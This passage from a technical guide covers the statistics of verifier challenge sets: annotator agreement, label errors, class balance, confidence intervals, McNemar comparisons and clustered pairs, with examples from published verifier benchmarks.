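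The builder should keep and publish the original labels alongside the final ones. Without them, readers can't calculate the agreement or see how many labels changed. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, the researchers altered program outputs in ways that should have either kept them valid or made them invalid, which gave every case a preset label. In a blinded review of 200 cases, two annotators agreed on 192, or 96%. After adjudication, the human labels contradicted four of the preset ones. The researchers reported these results separately and left the preset labels unchanged in their larger audit of 1,200 cases. Changing labels after seeing the verifier's verdicts could have hidden real verifier errors.

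The same review suggests that annotators will agree less often on a challenge set than on ordinary answers. Its annotators agreed on 96.7% of the main sample but on only 14 of 16 cases (87.5%) from tasks that the researchers had marked in advance as high-risk. The verifier's remaining errors were mainly at the limits of numerical tolerances and in judging whether two geometric models represented the same shape, where careful people can also disagree.

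### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who label at random will still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa compares their actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of all pairs on which the annotators agree. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own overall proportions of "correct" and "wrong" but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

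Suppose that two annotators label 200 pairs and disagree on eight. The result depends on how many pairs they call correct:

| | Each calls 100 pairs correct | Each calls 190 pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "correct" | 96 | 186 |
| Both choose "wrong" | 96 | 6 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.92 | 0.58 |

When each annotator labels 95% of the pairs as correct, the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.8 are good, so 96% agreement would be good enough on the balanced set but not on this one.

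The lower kappa is still somewhat informative. At least one annotator chose "wrong" for 14 pairs in the unbalanced set, and the annotators agreed on only six of those. That leaves very few wrong answers with reliable labels for measuring false acceptances. But a reader can't tell from kappa alone whether the problem is careless annotators or a shortage of wrong answers.

### Categories with only one label

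In a typical challenge set, every exact match is correct and every subtle error is wrong. Kappa is almost useless within categories like these, where every answer should get the same label. If both annotators call all 50 mixed-fact answers wrong, the observed and expected agreement are both 100%, and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. If one annotator calls all 50 wrong and the other calls 48 wrong, the observed and expected agreement are both 96%, so kappa is 0.

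Weng and Huang's results show the same effect in real data:

| Statements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| True description | 97.5% | 0.49 |
| One detail changed | 99.0% | 0.75 |
| Event denied | 98.2% | 0.71 |
| All 1,200 | 98.2% | 0.96 |

The annotators disagreed on only ten of the 400 true descriptions. But each annotator labelled 390 of them true, so the agreement expected by chance was already 95.1%, and ten disagreements were enough to lower kappa to 0.49. Across all 1,200 statements, about a third were true, so the expected agreement was 53% and kappa was much higher. Weng and Huang themselves explain the low kappa this way, noting that almost every item of a type receives the same label.

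A builder should calculate kappa for the whole set and report the number of disagreements in each category. Easy pairs raise the overall figure, which can hide lower agreement in a difficult category. If annotators agree on 90% of 212 difficult pairs and on all 61 exact matches, their overall agreement is about 92%.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for cases that kappa doesn't cover. It divides the observed disagreement, D_o, by the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

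α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if each labels only some of the pairs. For graded labels, it can also treat a difference between 0.7 and 0.8 as smaller than one between 0 and 1. It doesn't solve the problem of unbalanced labels. For the two examples of 200 pairs, alpha is 0.92 and 0.58, the same as kappa.

The full table of one annotator's labels against the other's is the most useful thing to publish beside whichever coefficient a builder chooses, because readers can calculate any agreement measure from it. They also need to know how many pairs were undecidable and how many labels adjudication changed.

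### What published agreement figures mean

The cross-domain VerifyBench reports agreement of 0.88 to 0.92, but its table of statistics doesn't identify the measure. If these figures are raw agreement, the annotators disagreed on 8% to 12% of the items. If they are kappa, the annotators disagreed on only about 4% to 6%, so about half as many labels are doubtful. The kappa calculation uses 50.5% as the agreement expected by chance, because 45% of the answers are correct and 55% are wrong.

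The terminal-environments review reports 96% raw agreement but no kappa. Its cases were evenly split between valid and invalid, so kappa would be about 0.92. This equals the top of VerifyBench's range if VerifyBench used kappa. If VerifyBench used raw agreement, the review's agreement is clearly better.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examines how verifier errors cluster among several answers to the same mathematics question. To measure the verifiers' accuracy, Xin collected human labels for 5,556 answers. Both annotators labelled 200 of these and agreed on every one, so raw agreement, kappa and alpha were all 1.00. If the 200 were a random sample, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

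Xin warns that perfect agreement is surprising for a task with ambiguous cases, and that it doesn't rule out shared bias. The annotators may have had similar backgrounds or shared unwritten conventions for borderline answers, or may not have worked independently enough. For a larger study, Xin recommends blinded double labelling in random order, with the adjudication procedure fixed in advance.

Shared bias is the main concern because two annotators who err independently will rarely both mislabel the same pair. Suppose each makes errors on 2% of the pairs. They will disagree on about 4%, as in the terminal-environments review, but both will be wrong on only 0.04%, or about a tenth of a pair in a set of 273. A careful adjudicator would fix the disagreements and leave almost no wrong labels. Any wrong labels that remain are probably there because both annotators made the same mistake, which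 no measure of agreement can detect.

Asking annotators for reasons helps a little. Weng and Huang's annotators marked the part of the video that contradicted each false statement. Their marks overlapped to within a second for 734 of the 775 statements that both called false, so they were mostly reacting to the same evidence. For answer pairs, the clause number annotators record under the sample rule can serve the same purpose. A stronger check is to give a random sample of the agreed pairs to someone with a different background.

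### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a verifier is right with probability a, and that a share e of the labels are wrong, independently of the verifier's errors. Its verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 3% of labels are wrong, a verifier that is right 97% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 94.2%. A perfect verifier would score 97%. The first verifier's apparent error rate is almost double its true one, and half of its apparent errors are label errors. As verifiers improve, label errors make up a larger share of their apparent errors, so the set eventually measures mostly label quality.

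*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* gives no agreement figure for the 273-pair set, so we don't know how much labelling errors affect its results. If 3% of the labels were wrong, about eight pairs would be mislabelled, and these could account for seven or eight of the protocol's 22 errors.

Independent label errors do less harm to comparisons, because the better verifier still scores higher on average. They multiply the gap between two verifiers by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of wrong labels, so with 3% wrong labels, a true gap of 10 points appears as 9.4.

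Errors that the verifier shares with the labels have the opposite effect, because two matching mistakes count as a correct verdict. If s is the share of pairs on which both the verifier and the label are wrong, then:

measured accuracy = a − e + 2s

The table applies this formula with 3% wrong labels:

| Verifier | True accuracy | Both wrong (s) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 97% |
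| Independent errors | 97% | 0.09% | 94.2% |
| Half its errors shared with the labels | 97% | 1.5% | 97% |
| All its errors shared with the labels | 97% | 3% | 100% |

The verifier that repeats every labelling mistake scores three points higher than the perfect one. A verifier can easily repeat these mistakes if annotators see a model's draft labels and approve them too quickly, and the builder then tests that model or a closely related one. For example, GPT-4o labelled Huang and colleagues' fixed set, so a verifier based on GPT-4o would have an unfair advantage on it. Annotators and a verifier can also make the same mistake independently, such as overlooking the same swapped digits.

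### Finding bad labels in existing sets

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in fact-checking benchmarks, where a model decides whether a document supports a statement. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Checking them all by hand would have taken too long, so they used language models to choose which ones people should read:

1. Four models judged each example and explained their verdicts. The researchers kept the 40% of examples on which at least one model disagreed with the existing label.
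2. Three model judges assessed whether the explanations were complete, coherent and well supported. Only 344 examples, about a fifth of the total, passed all three.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these, decided whether the model's reasoning was right, and noted anything debatable. This took about four minutes per example.

The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples. This figure isn't comparable with the 96% from the terminal-environments review, because the selection had left mainly the cases most open to dispute. The readers then rechecked many of their disagreements to correct slips. In the end, they classed 117 examples as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous, and only 68 as model errors.

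Together, the mislabelled and ambiguous examples make up 16% of the 1,749. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the data. A language model had removed about 42% of the examples at the start because their statements were too vague to check. The readers didn't look at the other 1,405 examples, which may contain more bad labels.

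Missing context caused 38% of the ambiguous cases, and unclear language caused 30%. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. About 10% involved numerical precision, as when a document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000. A written rule could settle most of the numerical cases in advance, but not the cases with missing context.

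Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the models. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

| Model | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
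| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind. The bad labels must have affected the two models differently, since independent label errors shrink gaps without favouring either model and would be unlikely to cause such a change.

Part of the change may come from the way Seo and colleagues found the bad labels. Their method could correct a label only if at least one of the four selecting models gave a different verdict, so every correction moved the labels towards the verdicts of at least one large general model. They left those four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them and may give many of the same verdicts. The readers also saw the model's argument before deciding, which could have swayed them. Two people had to agree on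 each correction, so most are probably right, but wrong labels that matched all four models' verdicts stayed in the set.

A builder who rechecks only the pairs a verifier appears to get wrong will overestimate the verifier's accuracy, because the errors it shares with the labels stay hidden. Suppose the labels and the verifier are each wrong on 3% of pairs, and half of these errors are shared. Rechecking only the disagreements corrects the label errors that aren't shared and raises the measured accuracy from 97% to 98.5%, although the true accuracy is still 97%. To avoid this, the builder should also recheck a random sample of the pairs on which the verifier and the label agree.

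### Removing disputed pairs or keeping them

After adjudication, a few pairs will still have no clear label. The case for removing them is that a verifier can't be right or wrong about a pair if informed people can defend either verdict. Leaving them in the main score adds noise and rewards verifiers for matching the adjudicator's choice by chance.

However, removing them makes the set easier and can make verifiers look better than they are, because in use a verifier has to accept or reject borderline answers too. All the models in Seo and colleagues' comparison scored between 8 and 13 points higher after the clean-up, though some of that gain came from the corrected labels. Deletion also makes it easy for the builder to drop pairs that a favoured verifier gets wrong.

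Some also argue that disagreement is information. If five of ten annotators accept "about 1,150 metres" for "1,149 metres", the even split accurately describes how people understand the question, and a single label would hide it. The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks, which had their third edition in 2025, follow this idea by scoring systems on how well they predict the spread of annotators' labels. If a verifier reports a probability, a builder could compare it with the share of annotators who accepted the answer.

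This argument applies only when people disagree because they interpret the question or rule differently. If one annotator misread a digit, the split is not evidence about the answer, and the builder should correct the label. Measuring a split takes more than two people, since two annotators can only produce 0%, 50% or 100%. If 11 of 273 pairs remain in dispute, getting eight more opinions on each pair takes 88 judgements, or about three hours at two minutes per judgement.

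Seo and colleagues kept their 159 ambiguous examples as a separate set, and the results show that the original labels are a poor basis for scoring such a set. Against those labels, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5, while random guessing would usually score between 40 and 50. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks had followed different conventions for ambiguous cases. Selection probably lowered the scores too, as it did on VerifyBench-Hard, because each example in the set had a label that at least one strong model had disagreed with.

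A more useful result from the same set is how often the two best models agreed, which doesn't depend on the labels. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. Verifiers are therefore less predictable on the cases that people dispute, and a builder who deletes those cases can't see this.

For a small challenge set, the best choice is to leave genuinely disputed pairs out of the main score and publish them as a separate group, with all the original labels and the reasons for them. The builder can report how often each verifier accepts these answers, instead of an accuracy. If one verifier accepts 90% and another 20%, the two follow different conventions, and a user can choose the one that suits the task.

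## Label balance, sample size and reading the score

On the 273-pair set, which has 144 correct answers and 129 wrong ones, a program that accepted every answer would score 52.7% for accuracy and 69.1% for F1. The text rules in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* have a lower F1, 58.7%, even though they reject 119 of the 129 wrong answers.

This baseline depends only on the share of correct answers in the set. If that share is π, accepting every answer gives an accuracy of π and an F1 of 2π / (1 + π). The baseline F1 is 33% when one answer in five is correct, 67% when half are, and 95% when nine in ten are. A verifier with an F1 of 90% is therefore far above the baseline when one answer in five is correct, but below it when nine in ten are.

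### Why F1 favours acceptance

F1 leaves out true rejections, so a verifier gets no direct credit for recognising a wrong answer. We can write it in counts as:

F1 = 2 × true acceptances / (answers accepted + right answers in the set)

Accepting one more answer always adds 1 to the bottom of the F1 fraction, and adds 2 to the top if the answer is right. On average, accepting an answer raises F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. The text rules rejected 199 answers, of which 80 (40%) were right. Half of the rules' F1 is 29%, so accepting all 199 would raise their score.

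The preference reverses if the same verifiers are scored with "wrong" as the positive class. Accepting everything then scores 0%, rejecting everything scores 64.2%, and the text rules score 72.6%.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that treats the two labels alike. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong answers. Youden's J, an older measure from medical testing, contains the same information on a different scale:

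J = true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate

balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. It is negative if the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Neither measure changes when the builder adds more right answers of the same difficulty.

| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | J |
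|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 52.7% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Text rules | 67.0% | 58.7% | 68.3% | 0.37 |
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 82.4% | 78.4% | 0.57 |
| Protocol | 91.9% | 92.7% | about 91.7% | 0.83 |

The main argument for J concerns benchmarks. If a model answers a share x of the questions correctly, the verifier reports a score of:

reported score = true-acceptance rate × x + false-acceptance rate × (1 − x)

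The gap between two models' reported scores is J times the gap in x. Suppose one model is right on 20% of questions and another on 30%. With the error rates from the 273-pair set, the plain prompt would give scores of 47.0% and 52.7%, a gap of 5.7 points instead of 10. The gap would be 8.3 points with the protocol and 3.7 points with the text rules. Collot and colleagues point out that this calculation assumes the judge has the same error rates for both models, which is false if it favours answers from models related to it.

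They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 62% for the judge with the highest F1.

J doesn't account for random noise, which matters in one of Collot and colleagues' examples. Judge A detects 25% of the positive cases and wrongly flags 2.5% of the negative ones, while judge B detects 20% and flags none. They call A better because its J is 0.225, compared with 0.200 for B. But A's false alarms make its estimates vary more. With 20% positive cases, as in the example, we calculate that A would need about a third more responses than B to detect the same small difference between two models. J is a good single measure, but readers still need both error rates.

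When a verifier supplies rewards, the sign of J may matter more than its size. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model group-based training with an equation for p, the probability that the model answers a question wrongly:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below. In this model, a noisy verifier with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards while training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python. The model's accuracy rose when J was above roughly zero and fell when it was below.

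All three verifiers tested on the 273-pair set have a positive J, so the equation predicts that training with any of them would eventually succeed. But the equation uses a single false-acceptance rate for all wrong answers. If the model starts giving a type of wrong answer that the verifier nearly always accepts, that rate can rise during training, and J can then fall below zero.

### The base rate in use

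Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, depends heavily on the base rate. If a share π of the answers in use is correct, then:

precision = π × true-acceptance rate / (π × true-acceptance rate + (1 − π) × false-acceptance rate)

The protocol's precision is about 89% on the 273-pair set, where 53% of the answers are correct. If only one answer in five were correct, as with a weak model on hard questions, its precision would fall to about 64%. The plain prompt's precision would fall from 74% to 39%, so most of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

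| Verifier | Precision, 20% correct | Precision, 80% correct | Accuracy, 20% correct | Accuracy, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules | 59% | 96% | 83% | 54% |
| Plain prompt | 39% | 91% | 70% | 87% |
| Protocol | about 64% | about 97% | about 88% | about 95% |

The base rate can change which verifier is more accurate. The plain prompt is 12 points more accurate than the text rules on the 273-pair set, but 13 points less accurate when 20% of answers are correct. The two are equally accurate when about 37% of answers are correct.

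These calculations assume that the error rates measured on the set also apply in use. They may not if the set consists of deliberately hard cases, because its wrong answers are harder to reject than ordinary ones. If nine in ten wrong answers in use were obvious, and the plain prompt accepted 1% of those and 36% of the rest, its overall false-acceptance rate would be about 4.5%. With 20% of answers correct, its precision would then be 84% instead of 39%. Predicting precision in use therefore requires error rates measured on a random sample of answers from that use.

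### The mix of categories

Easy pairs raise overall accuracy without any change in the verifier. If all three verifiers judged the 61 exact matches in the 273-pair set correctly, removing those pairs gives:

| Verifier | Accuracy, all 273 | Accuracy, other 212 | F1, all 273 | F1, other 212 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules | 67.0% | 57.5% | 58.7% | 6.3% |
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 73.1% | 82.4% | 71.6% |
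| Protocol | 91.9% | 89.6% | 92.7% | about 88% |

Without the exact matches, the text rules' F1 falls almost to zero, because 61 of their 64 true acceptances were exact matches. The protocol's lead over the plain prompt grows from 12.8 to 16.5 points, although it makes 35 fewer errors than the plain prompt in both cases.

A builder can remove the effect of category size by giving each category equal weight. The published scores for the 273-pair set don't include how the plain prompt's 46 false acceptances split between the two wrong categories, so its equally weighted accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 82%. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it doesn't represent ordinary use any better than the set's own proportions do. If the builder publishes the accuracy for each category, readers can apply their own weights.

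### Categories that contain only one label

Category scores can still mislead, because every rephrasing in the 273-pair set is correct and every subtle error is wrong. A verifier that tends to accept answers can therefore score well on rephrasings without being good at recognising them, and one that accepts everything will score 100% on rephrasings and 0% on subtle errors. The plain prompt accepted 72 of the 83 rephrasings (87%), assuming it accepted all the exact matches. That score may come partly from recognising the rewording and partly from a general tendency to accept answers, which also shows in the 36% of wrong answers it accepted.

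The remedy is to put right and wrong answers in every category and to make them in the same way:

| Category | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Converted unit | 1.149 km | 1.194 km |
| Full sentence | The bridge is 1,149 metres long. | The bridge is 1,194 metres long. |
| Added fact | 1,149 metres, opened in 1932 | 1,149 metres, opened in 1923 |

The items are minimal pairs, arranged so that the label can't be predicted from the category. A builder can then calculate J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for incorrect ones, within each category. Suppose one verifier accepts 95% of correct unit conversions and 60% of incorrect ones, while another accepts 85% and 10%. The first would look better if the category contained only correct answers, but its J is 0.35 and the second's is 0.75.

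Producing right and wrong answers in the same way includes using the same kind of writer for both. If a person writes the right conversions and a language model writes the wrong ones, a difference in style could reveal the label.

### Testing for shortcuts

Even a mixed set can contain clues that let a program guess the label without comparing the answers. For example, wrong answers may be longer because mixed-fact answers contain an extra fact. High word overlap with the reference can also indicate a wrong answer in a challenge set, because subtle errors often share more words with the reference than rephrasings do.

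A program could accept any candidate that is identical to the reference or shares few words with it, and reject everything in between. If it handled all 61 exact matches and 80% of the other pairs correctly, it would score 84% on a set like the 273-pair one, five points more than the plain prompt. But it would also accept wrong answers that share few words with the reference, such as "40 miles" for the length of the Sydney Harbour Bridge.

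A builder can look for such clues with two simple baselines. One is a small classifier that uses only the candidate answer, and the other uses only the answer's word overlap with the reference. Each trains on part of the set and predicts the labels of the rest. Both halves of a minimal pair must stay on the same side of the split. The overlap baseline should be able to learn that high overlap means "wrong". It is best to leave out exact matches, because no wrong answer can be identical to the reference.

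If 53% of the pairs are correct, a baseline with no useful clue should score about 53%, though with 273 pairs it could reach about 59% by chance. A score of 70% would mean that the wording often reveals the label. A large language model is a poor choice for the candidate-only baseline because it may recognise 1,149 metres as the length of a famous bridge, and its score would then reflect knowledge of the subject rather than a fault in the set.

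### The uncertainty in a score

A verifier's accuracy would have been slightly different if the builder had happened to choose other pairs of the same kinds. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, observes that researchers have mostly reported scores without any error bar. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion p measured on n pairs is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

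A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. This works for large samples and middling scores but fails near 0% and 100%. A verifier that gets all 50 pairs in a category right has a standard error of zero, which would make its accuracy exactly 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
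|---|---|---|
| Protocol, all pairs | 251 of 273 (91.9%) | 88.1% to 94.6% |
| Invented category | 45 of 50 (90%) | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| Invented category | 50 of 50 (100%) | 92.9% to 100% |
| Protocol, wrong answers accepted | 17 of 129 (13.2%) | 8.4% to 20.1% |

A builder most needs the results for single categories and error rates, but their intervals are much wider than the one for overall accuracy. With 17 false acceptances, the protocol's true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be one in 12 or one in five. *Where the Verifier Fails* reports a Wilson interval for every type of rewrite, including those with no failures. For one such type, tried 573 times, the interval runs up to 0.7%.

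These intervals reflect only random variation in which items were sampled. They don't account for wrong labels or for differences between the test pairs and ordinary answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Wang and colleagues picked their 273 pairs by hand, so the population is at best the pairs they might have picked by the same method.

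Five runs on 273 pairs give 1,365 verdicts, but repeated verdicts on the same pair aren't independent. Treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to 2.2. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each item and then calculating the standard error across items. In one of his examples, which assumes that difficulty is evenly spread, a second run reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. He also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the system under test.

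### How many pairs to collect

To estimate a rate p to within ±d, a builder needs about:

n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / d²

| Desired precision | Expected rate 90% or 10% | Expected rate 80% or 20% | Expected rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 62 | 97 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 246 | 385 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 683 | 1,068 |

The formula is only approximate for the smallest samples. The numbers apply to each rate the builder wants to report, not to the whole set. Measuring a 10% false-acceptance rate to within five percentage points takes 139 wrong answers, and measuring it separately for four kinds of error takes 556. With 50 pairs per category, a builder can find a serious weakness but can't reliably distinguish 85% accuracy from 95%.

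### Comparing two verifiers

When two verifiers judge the same pairs, checking whether their intervals overlap wastes information. Pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't show which verifier is better, so McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one is right. If the verifiers are equally good, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose that verifier A is right on 251 of 273 pairs and verifier B on 240, a difference of four points. The evidence depends on how those results overlap:

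| | Mostly the same errors | Mostly different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 238 | 225 |
| Only A right | 13 | 26 |
| Only B right | 2 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 7 |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 0.7% | 12% |
| 95% interval for A's lead | 1.3 to 6.8 points | −0.5 to 8.6 points |

In the left-hand column, A is almost certainly better on pairs of this kind, while its lead in the right-hand column could easily be luck. A reader can't work out which column applies from two separately published accuracies. Without the overlap, the standard calculation gives an interval of −1.0 to 9.1 points for A's lead.

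*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* doesn't report how many errors its verifiers share, but the protocol's lead over the plain prompt is large enough that this doesn't matter. The evidence for that lead is weakest if they share no errors, in which case the protocol alone is right on 57 pairs and the plain prompt alone is right on 22. If the two were equally accurate, a split that uneven would arise less than once in 1,000 tries. In the same worst case for the plain prompt and the text rules, the plain prompt alone is right on 90 pairs and the text rules alone are right on 57, which would arise less than once in 100 tries. Both conclusions assume that the pairs are independent and that each verifier's scores come from a single set of verdicts.

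Miller gives a formula for planning such comparisons. For right-or-wrong verdicts, it simplifies to roughly:

n = 7.85 × (share of pairs on which only one verifier is right) / (difference to detect)²

If exactly one of two verifiers is right on 10% of the pairs, a set of 273 pairs gives an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 5.4 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a three-point lead with the same probability would take about 870 pairs. Testing many verifiers needs more caution, because ten verifiers make 45 possible comparisons, and about two of those would look significant by chance even if all ten were equally good.

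### Pairs that share a question

The calculations so far treat the pairs as independent, but a builder often writes several candidates for the same question. If a verifier can't parse the reference answer, it may misjudge all of them. Miller corrects for this by adding up the errors within each question before calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this correction tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

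A quick estimate uses the design effect, where m is the number of candidates per question and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same question:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent pairs. Suppose a set has 70 questions with four candidates each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1.6, so the 280 pairs are equivalent to about 175 independent pairs, and the intervals should be 26% wider than if all 280 were independent.

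Real correlations can be much higher. Xin sampled eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics questions and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on the same question. At that level, eight answers give as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with a written unit and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question. Sampled answers from one model also probably resemble each other more than candidates that a builder deliberately varies.

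Minimal pairs can instead make the ordinary confidence interval for overall accuracy too wide. A verifier that misses the edited detail is usually right about exactly one of the two candidates, so its errors within a pair are negatively correlated. The false-acceptance rate still needs the usual correction if several wrong answers share a question.

Resampling whole questions handles both cases, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does the same with paraphrases. The builder draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the candidates for each one, recalculates the score and repeats the process several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of those scores. The same procedure can replace McNemar's test when applied to the difference between two verifiers' scores. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* doesn't report how many questions its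 273 pairs came from, so its interval of 88.1% to 94.6% may be too narrow.

### A comparison with Principia VerifyBench

Principia VerifyBench, published in March 2026, is similar in size but much narrower. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues built it for *Reasoning over mathematical objects* to test whether verifiers can match answers such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions. They took 100 answers that Math-Verify accepted and OpenAI's o3 rejected, and 100 that o3 accepted and Math-Verify rejected. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both gave the same definite label. Of these, 75 match the reference and 93 don't, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 44.6% and an F1 of 61.7%.

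| Verifier | Right verdicts (of 168) | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 160 | 95.2% | 90.9% to 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 159 | 94.6% | 90.1% to 97.2% |
| o3 | 158 | 94.0% | 89.4% to 96.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 157 | 93.5% | 88.7% to 96.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 154 | 91.7% | 86.5% to 95.0% |
| Math-Verify | 10 | 6.0% | 3.3% to 10.6% |

The top four scores are each one item apart. Even if GPT-OSS-120B were right on every item that Qwen3-14B got right, plus three more, McNemar's test would give a 25% probability of a split that uneven arising by chance. A lead must be at least six items to reach the 5% level. The two GPT-OSS models also wrote the answers in the set, which might help them as judges.

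The scores of o3 and Math-Verify add up to 100% by construction, because they disagreed on every item and one of them had to be right. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the selection was adversarial for Math-Verify. The selection also creates a shortcut, because a program that ran Math-Verify and returned the opposite verdict would score 94.0%, the same as o3.

Because the set takes 100 disagreements in each direction, it doesn't show how common each kind is. The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 answers in the set and wrongly rejected 70. Wrong rejections may still be its more common error overall, since there may be many more cases in which it rejects and o3 accepts. The labelling also removed 25 of the 100 answers that only o3 had accepted, but just seven of the 100 that only Math-Verify had accepted. If o3 was wrong more often on these disputed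 answers than on those that were kept, its 94% is too high.

Error rates from a set made only of disagreements can be a very poor guide to training. On these 168 items, Math-Verify has a J of −0.88. General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task, has a J of about 0.77 on the items it judged. If those values applied in training, the equation in *Rate or Fate?* would predict that Math-Verify makes a model worse and general-verifier makes it better. Aggarwal and colleagues found the reverse when they trained the same small model with each verifier on their own problems. The average benchmark score rose from 13.3% to 16.3% with Math-Verify and fell to 9.5% with general-verifier. They conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can damage training, but the results also show that a set of disagreements reveals little about how a verifier handles all the other answers.

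A score can also make a verifier look better than it is by leaving out items on which it gave no usable verdict. General-verifier's published accuracy implies 29 errors, but its precision and recall account for only 19. The figures fit if it gave no usable verdict on ten items, which were counted as errors in its accuracy but left out of the other two measures. The effect can be much larger than this. On Xin's 5,556 human-labelled answers, a numerical checker was right on 98.2% of the answers it judged, but it judged only 31% of them. A strict text comparison judged every answer and was right on 75.9%.

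### What to ask for

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a verifier's score, and the last column shows how much of it *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* provides. The list includes the verifier's exact settings because they can determine the result. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, a checker accepted anywhere from 0% to 100% of answers in scientific notation, depending on the implementation.

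| What to report | What a reader can do with it | Given for the 273-pair set? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs in each category, with each label | calculate the always-accept baseline | yes |
| Number of different questions | correct the intervals for shared questions | no |
| True and false acceptances and rejections, and missing verdicts | calculate any measure at any base rate | no, but accuracy and F1 almost determine the counts |
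| The same counts for each category | find the weakness and change the weights | no |
| 95% intervals for both error rates | see how much could be luck | no |
| Pairs that only one of two verifiers got right | run McNemar's test | no |
| Scores of the candidate-only and word-overlap baselines | check for shortcuts | no |
| Verifier version, prompt, temperature and cut-off | repeat the test | model, prompts and temperature, but no cut-off |
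| Every pair with its label and each verifier's verdict | calculate everything above except the settings | no |
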